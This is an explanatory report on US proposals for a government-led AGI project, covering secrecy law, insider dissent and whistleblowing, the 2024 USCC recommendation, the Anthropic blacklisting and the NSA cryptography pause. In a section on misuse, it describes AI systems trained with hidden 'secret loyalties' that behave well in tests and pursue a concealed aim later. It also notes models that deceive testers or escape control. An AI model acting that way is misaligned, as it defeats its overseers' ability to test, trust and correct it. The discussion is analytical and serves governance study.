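# Secrecy and dissent in proposals for a government-led AGI project

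## What a government-led AGI project is and how official secrecy works

In a government-led AGI project, a state directs the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as people across all cognitive tasks. The state could own the developers or contract with them. In the United States, private companies build the leading systems today. Several proposals would put the government in charge, and the researchers would then work under the rules that protect military and intelligence secrets.

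Proposals define AGI differently. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI that would be as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard but not the second. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, uses the lower standard. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, writes mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. These differences matter little for secrecy, since a government would want to keep any of these systems secret.

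### Why some people want the state to lead

Proposals for a government-led AGI project usually start from rivalry with China. The commissioners warned that whichever country gains the lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power, although they judged that the United States was then ahead in AI models. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a military conflict.

A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal the model's weights, the trained parameters that hold what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help. The consultancy Gladstone AI went further in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated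 every leading American lab.

US agencies have since publicly described a different kind of copying. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale "distillation", in which a developer sends another developer's model huge numbers of requests and trains its own model on the answers. This doesn't require breaking into a data center, and securing the weights wouldn't prevent it as long as companies sell access to the public. The advisory therefore supports the worry about China better than it supports the case for a secret facility.

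The last motive is control of a technology with military uses. Aschenbrenner expects that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and he thinks it would be absurd for a chief executive or a nonprofit board to command it. He would rather trust the institutions that already restrain the armed forces: courts, laws, and generals who refuse illegal orders.

That argument has a weak point. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, observes that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. A leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person no longer needs their cooperation, so their refusal would not stop an order. Forethought's researchers advise governments to avoid a single centralized project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Gibbons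 (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear precedent offers little reassurance to people who fear concentrated power, because the US president alone can order a nuclear launch.

Recent tests help explain the military interest. On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, and until April no model had completed even the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The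 testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get this performance, but whoever controls a model can also switch off its safeguards.

American policy in 2026 still leaves AI development to companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, commits the government to working with the private sector. It encourages developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators 30 days of access to advanced models before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). But the arrangement is not settled, as President Trump spoke favorably that same month about partial government ownership of AI companies (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026).

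### How a document becomes secret

Most of the American secrecy system rests on presidential orders, and the basic rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Supreme Court has written that the president's power over classified information comes primarily from the role of commander in chief. The Court has never directly decided how far Congress may limit that power, as the Congressional Research Service (2022) notes.

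Under that order, an official may classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it by or for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The official must also expect that disclosure could damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage. Because of the second condition, research that an AI company funds itself generally stays outside these rules until the government gains some control over it, for example through a contract.

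Suppose an engineer who works for a contractor on a government-led AGI project tests a new model on the control software of a power grid. The model finds a way to shut the grid down, and she writes a twelve-page report.

The engineer has no authority to make an original classification decision. If she believes the report needs classification, she must protect it as the order requires and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. An official there picks one of three levels. "Confidential" is for information whose disclosure could cause damage to national security, "Secret" is for serious damage, and "Top Secret" is for exceptionally grave damage. The official chooses Top Secret, marks which portions of the report are classified, and records a reason and a date when the secrecy should end. If no earlier date suits, the period is usually ten years, but the official can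 set up to 25.

A colleague now asks to read the report. He has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a clearance, an official finding that the government may trust him with secrets up to a given level. The U.S. Code's *Access to Classified Information* (1996) bases that finding on a background investigation and a judgment that access is "clearly consistent" with national security interests. The White House order also requires a need-to-know, meaning that he must need this particular information to perform or assist in a "lawful and authorized governmental function". As the holder of the report, the engineer has to check all of this herself before she hands it over. She refuses because he works on speech recognition and doesn't need the report for that work.

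A month later the agency decides that even these limits are too loose for grid attacks, and it places the report in a compartment, a set of secrets open only to people admitted by name. The order calls this a special access program. Only a few senior officials can create one without special permission from the president, and they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules cannot protect it. The agency adds the engineer to the list and briefs her on the program, which is known as being "read in". Her manager, who has the same clearance but is not on the list, can no longer read the report. For the most sensitive programs, an agency may deny access to everyone in the office that oversees the classification system except its director.

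Classification also applies to the information in a document, so if the engineer summarizes the report in an email, the email carries the same classification. Officials can even classify a collection of harmless facts if the facts together reveal something new and damaging.

The order forbids officials to classify anything to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. It also tells people with authorized access to challenge a marking they believe is wrong, forbids retribution against them, and lets them appeal to an interagency panel. These rules are a real safeguard against careless overclassification, but a much weaker one against a determined wrongdoer at the top. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, and an agency head who loses before the panel can appeal to the president while the information stays secret. Even a successful challenge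 would change only the marking, with no investigation of the underlying conduct.

### Four kinds of objection

In a classified project, who can lawfully receive an insider's complaint depends on what kind of complaint it is. It is therefore dangerous to call all such complaints "whistleblowing", as people often do.

| Act | What the engineer might do | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical objection | Argue that the grid tests were too easy and understate the danger | Supervisors, safety staff or a technical review panel |
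| Policy dissent | Argue that the project should not develop grid attacks at all | The project's leaders or policymakers, often through a dissent channel |
| Lawful disclosure | Report that an official has ordered an illegal use of the model | A recipient the law allows, such as an inspector general or certain members of Congress |
| Leak | Send the classified report to a newspaper | Nobody: the lack of authorization is what makes it a leak |

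A dissent channel is a formal procedure for objecting to a policy or technical decision inside an organization. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that must resolve it, and finds the second kind mostly at agencies where the disputes are technical. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, a three-person panel reviews an employee's objection. Ideally, the panelists have relevant expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command. Policy dissent is harder to resolve this way. An engineer who opposes all attacks on power grids may not be accusing anyone of breaking a law or misreading a test, and she may lose even after a fair hearing.

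Lawful disclosure involves an accusation. An inspector general is an official inside an agency who investigates waste, abuse and illegality and reports to the agency head and to Congress. Whistleblower statutes set the conditions for disclosing to an inspector general or to Congress. In all of the first three rows, anyone who receives classified details must also be authorized to have them, so an employee can't share them with a sympathetic manager who lacks that authorization.

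The White House order defines an unauthorized disclosure as "a communication or physical transfer of classified information to an unauthorized recipient". This definition applies regardless of motive or whether the information proves a crime. An engineer who gives a reporter classified evidence of a felony has made an unauthorized disclosure. So has one who shows it to a colleague who is fully cleared but outside the compartment, even if she only wants a second opinion. Administrative penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access, and criminal law can also apply.

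### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means using the project's AI unlawfully or to serve the private or partisan power of those who control it. The clearest example is unlawful surveillance, such as an official having the model read the private messages of thousands of citizens without the warrants the law requires.

An administration might use the model for partisan ends, such as searching government files for material that would embarrass its opponents before an election, or writing propaganda for the governing party. Some of these uses would break existing laws and others might not. The researchers at Forethought want an explicit rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. Without one, an employee could see an obvious abuse of power and still struggle to name the law it violates, which would weaken a complaint to an office that investigates illegality.

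The remaining example is a model trained to serve one official, which can happen openly or covertly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military openly trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first when they conflict. The covert version is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group that is trained into an AI system. Such a system would behave correctly in tests and pursue its hidden aim later. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. A project leader whose engineers were AI systems could order them to plant the loyalty in the next generation without any human employee needing to know.

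An unsafe model does things its developers did not intend, such as deceiving its testers or escaping their control. Misuse is a different problem, because a misused model may do exactly what somebody in charge intended. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers choose. Improving it does not remove the danger of misuse, and may make a model more dependable for whoever gives the orders.

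Warnings about dangerous capabilities and reports of misuse need different recipients. Hastings-Woodhouse would send warnings about dangerous capabilities to the project's board, designated officials in the executive branch, and internal audit and risk teams. That is sensible for an unsafe model, since the leaders would normally want to know that they are losing control of it, and technical experts can examine the evidence. But a report of misuse sent the same way could reach the person who ordered the misuse. It needs a recipient outside that person's control, with the clearance to see the evidence and the power to investigate. A panel of engineers also has no special competence to decide whether a surveillance program is legal.

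A person reporting a problem will sometimes not know its cause. For example, an engineer might notice that the model drops its usual refusals whenever a request appears to come from one particular official. A flaw in the training data could explain this, but so could a secret loyalty that someone planted in the model. If she reports it as a technical fault, she may alert the person responsible. If she takes it to an inspector general, the investigators may have to ask the same technical team what it means.

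## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-style AGI program

The most prominent call for a government-led AGI project came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which has no power to start one. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security and to recommend laws and policies. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commission member Michael Kuiken explained that Congress was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization at the time and wanted a body to monitor both China and the executive branch. The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes an annual report that neither Congress nor the president has to act on.

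All 12 commissioners voted to approve USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), according to its opening letter. They had heard 59 witnesses and agreed on 32 recommendations, and they listed the AGI program first among the ten they considered most important. The unanimous vote shows that no commissioner objected strongly enough to vote against the report. It is weaker evidence that all 12 had examined the AGI proposal closely, because the report also covered unsafe consumer goods, the Middle East and Hong Kong.

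### What the commission asked for

In only a few sentences, the commissioners urged Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. They defined AGI as performing at human level in every cognitive domain and better than the best people at every task. They proposed no test for either condition and named nobody to judge whether a system had met them, so it is unclear when the race would end.

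They then listed two actions for Congress. One was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Federal agencies ordinarily depend on money that Congress approves each year. Multiyear authority lets them make longer commitments to suppliers, which suits data centers that take years to build and pay for. It also gives lawmakers fewer routine occasions to ask about progress.

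The other action was to have the secretary of defense give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a "DX rating", the highest priority rating for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before others. The commissioners didn't define the ecosystem. The term could cover only advanced chips, or also power equipment, cooling systems and much else that a data center needs.

### The evidence for a race

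The technology chapter of the commission's report describes an American lead. In August 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 67 percent of the world's cloud computing market, and China's three largest providers held about 8 percent. Industry insiders told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years.

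The chapter also contains signs that the lead was shrinking. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of the world's top 2 percent of AI researchers working in China rose from under 3 percent to 12 percent, while the share working in the United States fell from 65 to 57 percent. By June 2024, some analysts thought two Chinese models matched OpenAI's GPT-4 by some measures.

That is reasonable evidence of commercial competition, but it doesn't show that China had begun a crash program for AGI. The commissioners counted about 50 Chinese companies developing AI models. They quoted the head of Baidu, one of the largest, complaining that there were "too many" large language models and that this wasted computing power. A country concentrating its resources on a single secret project would be unlikely to have that problem. The chapter's figures on military AI, which the commissioners called a dated snapshot,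 come from Chinese contracts awarded between April and November 2020. Most of the AI-related contracts were for autonomous vehicles and for intelligence and surveillance systems.

The chapter also doesn't settle whether a state program is a good way to win. China came to dominate battery manufacturing after at least $230.9 billion in government support for electric vehicles and batteries between 2009 and 2023. But researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most of the Chinese government's investment funds for strategic industries fell short of their goals, partly because of bureaucracy and poor management. The battery case shows that subsidies can help expand manufacturing, but it is much less clear that they can produce a research breakthrough on schedule.

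Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI program to the other commissioners, gave a different argument in a February 2025 interview with Axios. He thought the United States should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not count on its intelligence agencies for a warning. A month earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that impressed many American researchers, and the interviewer asked whether this had made the matter more urgent. Kuiken's precaution may be sensible, since a large program takes years to set up. However, it would justify a race whether or not anyone found a Chinese AGI project, so Congress can't use it to decide how large the American program should be or what risks would be worth accepting to speed it up.

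The public evidence may also be incomplete. The commission receives classified briefings and can put what it learns in a classified annex to its report, so readers without a clearance cannot tell whether the commissioners had stronger grounds than they published. The problem would be much larger inside a secret project, where the case for going faster might rest on intelligence that most of the staff were not allowed to see.

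### Contracts with companies

The phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests much more than the recommendation contains. The Washington Times (2024) described the commission's model as the secret crash project that built the first nuclear bomb. Kuiken told Axios that the AGI program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and said of the details, "We sort of left that to the executive branch." He also described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as contracts with industry. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a news report from the day of the release, noted that the commission emphasized public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy.

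Kuiken is right that contractors did much of the wartime work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California operated the laboratory at Los Alamos. But the Army directed the project, the government owned the main plants and the bombs, and military security officers controlled what the scientists could discuss. A contract alone does not give the government that kind of ownership or control. The government could pay an AI company for access to a model that the company also sells to the public, or it could pay for one that only the government may use, built in a guarded facility by staff with security clearances. The commission's wording would permit either arrangement, because "acquiring" an AGI capability could mean buying a service or taking possession of the weights.

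This choice matters more to the people doing the work than the historical comparison does. Research under a government contract can become classified even if the researcher still works for a private company in the same office. An AGI program run entirely through contracts could put a large part of the industry under official secrecy without nationalizing any companies.

Axios also asked whether the commissioners had considered the danger of humans losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" that would need discussion, and said he would rather see the American government have the capability than the Chinese one. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was more worried about complacency than about a lack of regulation. Both answers concern which country gets AGI first. In the published interview, which Axios condensed, neither man discussed what should happen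 if an American official misused AGI, though nobody asked them to.

### What the commission left out

The recommendation does not mention classification, clearances, inspectors general or whistleblowers. The commissioners named the secretary of defense to assign the DX rating, but they named no agency to run the program and no one to oversee it. They did not ask for regular reports to Congress.

Brevity partly explains why the AGI recommendation leaves such matters for later, but the same commissioners specified who should oversee whom when the aim was to keep technology from China. In the technology chapter, they wanted the Department of Health and Human Services to conduct "ongoing oversight" of Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies. On export controls, they proposed a task force with its own budget and staff, reporting to the national security advisor. They also wanted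 the Commerce Department to inform congressional committees within 30 days whenever it licensed an export to a company on its restricted list.

The commission's mandate probably better explains the omission. Congress told it to study the security implications of the economic relationship with China, and abuse of power by American officials lies outside that subject. If so, the omission reflects what the commissioners were thinking about and doesn't show that they wanted a program without safeguards.

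The omission also leaves most legal questions open. Congress would have to pass a law to create the program, and that law could require an inspector general, reports to particular committees, or protection for employees who disclose wrongdoing. Existing whistleblower laws might cover some of the staff even if Congress added nothing. It would be unfair to fault a few sentences of advice for lacking the details of a finished design.

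If Congress enacted only the two listed actions, the executive branch would choose the agency, negotiate the contracts and decide what was secret. An engineer at an AI company who learned of an illegal use of the model would have to find out which agency held the contract to know which inspector general had authority over it. If the order had come from the top of the executive branch, the people she wanted to report would also have designed the rules for reporting them. The commission's text would not forbid her from exposing the misuse, but it would give her no lawful way to do it. Her position would depend entirely on other laws and on choices that officials had yet to make.

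### What happened afterwards

In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials. Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up, but Congress was occupied with a large budget bill. Two years after the recommendation, there is no publicly known federal program to race to AGI like the one the commission described.

The commission's priorities also changed. Its 12 members again voted unanimously for the next report, USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported that the leading recommendation this time was a single federal body for economic statecraft, the use of tools such as sanctions and export controls. The commissioners also called for a large national effort in quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum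 tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes them on what the leading country in quantum would gain, with artificial intelligence added in parentheses.

USCC's *Two Loops*, a working paper from March 2026, keeps the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on a different kind of advantage. It argues that China can use open AI models across its factories to gather industrial data that competitors lack, while relying less on the most advanced chips. If this is correct, an American program that reached AGI first might do little to offset the advantage China is building in manufacturing.

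Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI program to Axios, were the commission's chair and vice chair by the time USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18. Yet the program is not among the AI proposals in Radio Free Asia's summary of the report, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The commissioners want independent security assessments before Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are used for designated purposes such as critical infrastructure. They also want exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China will not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.

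On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which called for a national effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order put the Energy Department in charge of a computing platform that would combine the government's scientific data with supercomputers and AI models. Researchers would use it to train models for science and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order's stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery, and it does not commit the government to building AGI.

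Genesis therefore only partly resembles the commission's proposal. It has a government department in charge, which the commission never specified, and it relies on cooperation with private companies, as Kuiken had wanted. It does not carry out his plan for a race to AGI, and the shared comparison to the Manhattan Project doesn't prove that the commission inspired it. The Energy Department grew out of the Manhattan Project and runs the laboratories that came from it, so its officials could easily have made the comparison themselves.

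The Genesis order is more explicit about secrecy than the commission was. The energy secretary must run the platform under the applicable rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside collaborators must go through vetting before they use its data, models or computers, and they must follow rules on classification, privacy and export control. A company researcher who joined a sensitive part of the mission could thus take on secrecy duties without working on AGI. The order's main provision for accountability is an annual report from the energy secretary to the president. An employee who wanted to report misuse would have to rely on existing protections at the Energy Department, which has its own inspector general.

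## Degrees of government control, from contracts to ownership

A government can direct much of an AI company's work without owning any of the company. Its involvement could range from warning the company about foreign spies to seizing it, with many options in between. In the table below, government control generally increases from top to bottom. The entries describe the usual position under American law, which a particular contract or statute could change.

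| Degree of control | Who employs the researchers | Who can order secrecy | Whose complaint rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security help and shared intelligence | The company | The company for its own work, the government for what it shares | The company's, plus ordinary whistleblower law |
| Procurement terms | The company | The customer agency, for work under the contract | Federal rules for contractors' employees |
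| Tests before release and early access | The company (the government employs its own testers) | The company for the model, the agency for its test results | Ordinary whistleblower law for developers, federal rules for testers |
| Blacklisting | The company | No change | No change |
| Public-private project | Mostly companies | The lead agency | Contractor rules for company staff, federal employee rules for officials |
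| Single project with a monopoly on computing power | Companies, the government or both | The lead agency, for nearly all advanced work | The same, but with no rival lab to move to |
| Government ownership | The government, or a contractor running its laboratory | The agency in charge | Federal employee or contractor rules |

Intelligence agencies have complaint rules of their own. Two engineers doing identical work could therefore have different rights because different agencies signed their contracts.

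### Help, audits and early access

At the lowest level of government control, an agency might tell a company which hackers are targeting it. The few employees who receive classified intelligence need clearances, but the company's own research is not classified.

The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 also belongs near the bottom of the scale. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering binding rules, so that could change. On December 3 the White House said the companies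 had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These promises don't put anyone under official secrecy. A worried employee would still depend on the company's procedures and ordinary whistleblower law, unless the company let staff take their concerns to the auditors.

A contract can bring a company's staff under official secrecy, but it also gives them some protection if they report wrongdoing connected with the contract to the agency's inspector general or to Congress.

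Early access lets officials learn about a model before the public can use it. The White House's June 2026 order made this voluntary, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes something closer to licensing. VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he names neither the models nor his sources.

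VandeHei thinks this is sensible, and it may well have kept dangerous models off the market. But an official could hold back a safe model to punish a company, or approve a dangerous one as a favor. If the government had never published the standard for approval, an employee who suspected this would have trouble showing that the official had broken a rule.

### The blacklisting of Anthropic

The government can also use its buying power as a threat. Anthropic had sold its Claude models to the military under terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27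 to accept and that the company refused the day before the deadline. He had also threatened to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

Instead, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also told every federal agency to stop using the company's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ban on contractors was potentially the most damaging part. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google, both military contractors, supply the computers Anthropic runs on. They compare Hegseth's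 approach to "the beginning of a partial nationalization", because it would teach other developers not to negotiate.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. One law lets the Pentagon act without warning the company. A judge in California blocked the designation under that law in March and set it aside on August 27, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The other law, passed in 2018, normally requires 30 days' notice but has a faster route for urgent cases. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under this law, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably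 "suffer some irreparable harm".

On September 25 the same court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. It also said that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to Krumins and Ligon's (2026) summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted that the blacklisting would fail in court, but so far they have been right about only one of the two designations. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

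The Pentagon had a real concern about depending on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of essential technology. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan around such a supplier. Endrias and Rozenshtein accept that the supplier could be unreliable but answer that the Pentagon could have bought from a competitor instead.

The designation gave the government no new power over what Anthropic's employees could say, but the contract terms behind the dispute still matter to insiders. If a contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans, an engineer who learns of it can report a breach of contract, and her employer has its own reason to object. If it instead allows any lawful use, she has to show that the surveillance is illegal, and the officials who ordered it may already have a legal opinion that it isn't.

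### The request to pause cryptography research

VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. In the autumn of 2026, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this work and to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

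In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, two unnamed sources say that Google had paused too. They also say the NSA was considering whether to demand that people in the AI industry get security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and that the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei is also less certain that every company complied with the request to pause.

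Classification rules would normally not cover mathematics that a company funds itself, but a clearance requirement could get around that limit by making secrecy a condition of doing the work. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own results classified and lose access to them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian accused the government of "nationalising" the field and predicted that foreign companies would do the work anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The companies still own their models and employ their researchers, so this is not nationalization in the legal sense. The word describes the effect better, because a government agency would decide who could work on this one subject and who could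 see the results.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It reads other people's messages, so a weakness in encryption is useful to it, and a right to look first would let it learn of the weakness before anyone could fix it. In this case it warned the public in early December, sooner than the companies had expected. But a cleared researcher who suspected the agency of concealing a flaw to spy on Americans would need its permission to show the evidence to most of the people who could confirm her suspicion.

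### Soft nationalization and the forecasts

The governance researchers Cheng and Katzke anticipated this piecemeal growth of control in 2024 and called it "soft nationalization". They argued that a consolidated government project was unlikely because, in contrast to the nuclear research of the 1940s, AI development already had more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Much of it also happened inside companies too large for the government to buy. A takeover would also remove the competition that many policymakers credit for the American lead.

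Cheng and Katzke expected the government to use tools less drastic than full ownership whenever national security seemed to require them. It could place officials inside labs, require approval for large training runs, restrict customers or appoint board members, and combine these measures until it had the control it wanted. It would take full ownership only as a last resort. Cheng and Katzke offered this as a prediction and did not endorse it.

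The events of 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. The argument about cost is less convincing if the government wants only a company's most advanced models and the people who build them. Cheng and Katzke acknowledged that taking over one laboratory would be much cheaper than taking over Google, although they thought it would still damage the parent company.

Aschenbrenner predicted the opposite, expecting some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) quantified this disagreement through a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Participants estimated who would build the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming it appeared in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both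 decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model, so a president's power to halt a company's training run would not be enough. Nothing reported in 2026 meets both conditions.

On average, the participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34 percent. They divided it as follows:

| Form of project | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of laboratories | 14% |
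| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalization of a company partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% |

The participants thought that if the government took charge, it would most likely work through companies, so many of the researchers would probably be contractors' employees. They also saw a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control such a project. That control would affect where those employees could complain.

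These estimates are rough. The average 90 percent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 percent, and discussion barely changed anyone's mind. The estimates depend heavily on which precedents one considers relevant, since the government led 78 percent of the past megaprojects in the workshop's data but only 23 percent of the past AI developments. The forecasting site Metaculus gave 13 percent on a similar question. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) treated the workshop as confirmation that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, a much stronger conclusion than a 34 percent estimate can support. It called for a public-private project modeled on the American COVID-19 vaccine program, with the government setting goals, coordinating computing power and providing security.

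Companies might ask for such a project. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants had to respond to a leading American lab that claimed to have reached AGI and requested direct government support. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that light regulation can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes important to military and economic power. They also describe a national project that would seek unilateral control over AI development worldwide.

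Researchers who object to a company's decisions have an informal protection today, because they can resign and join a competitor, and outside labs can test whether claims about a model are plausible. If one project held nearly all the computing power needed for advanced models, researchers who left would have no comparable job to go to, and few outsiders could check their claims.

### Seizure and compensation

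In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman urges the American left to fully nationalize the AI companies, using the Defense Production Act, and to pay their owners nothing. He argues that a handful of untrustworthy owners control a weapon of mass destruction that is becoming part of the security state, and that the public should take it from them. Public ownership also has some support on the right, though President Trump's favorable remarks in June concerned only partial ownership.

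Ackerman's plan relies on the Defense Production Act, which gives its powers to the president. The security agencies Ackerman distrusts could therefore end up running the technology under official secrecy. Congress could design a more independent public owner, but that would take a new law.

A president who tried to seize the companies without Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The majority held that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's order. Congress had considered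 and rejected such a power in 1947.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the standard framework for analyzing presidential power. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. The legality of an order to seize an AI company would therefore depend largely on whether a statute allowed it.

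*Youngstown* protects companies much better than it protects their employees. The steel companies knew about the seizure and had strong reasons to sue, but if a company quietly agrees to an NSA request, there may be nobody to bring a case. The decision also doesn't stop the government from attaching secrecy rules to a contract. Even a seizure might change little about daily work, since Truman's commerce secretary told the steel companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

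If Congress did authorize a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would still require "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. Courts usually set this compensation at the property's market value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, so a company could seek payment for its model weights and training methods as well as its buildings. Ackerman's proposal to pay nothing would violate the compensation requirement unless the courts decided that the government had not "taken" the property. Congress could not remove that requirement by passing an ordinary law.

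### The case for private ownership

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model that would make a government takeover even harder. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. Rival powers could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop a dangerous model, but it would promise not to nationalize them. Some data centers might be in other countries, where they would be harder to seize.

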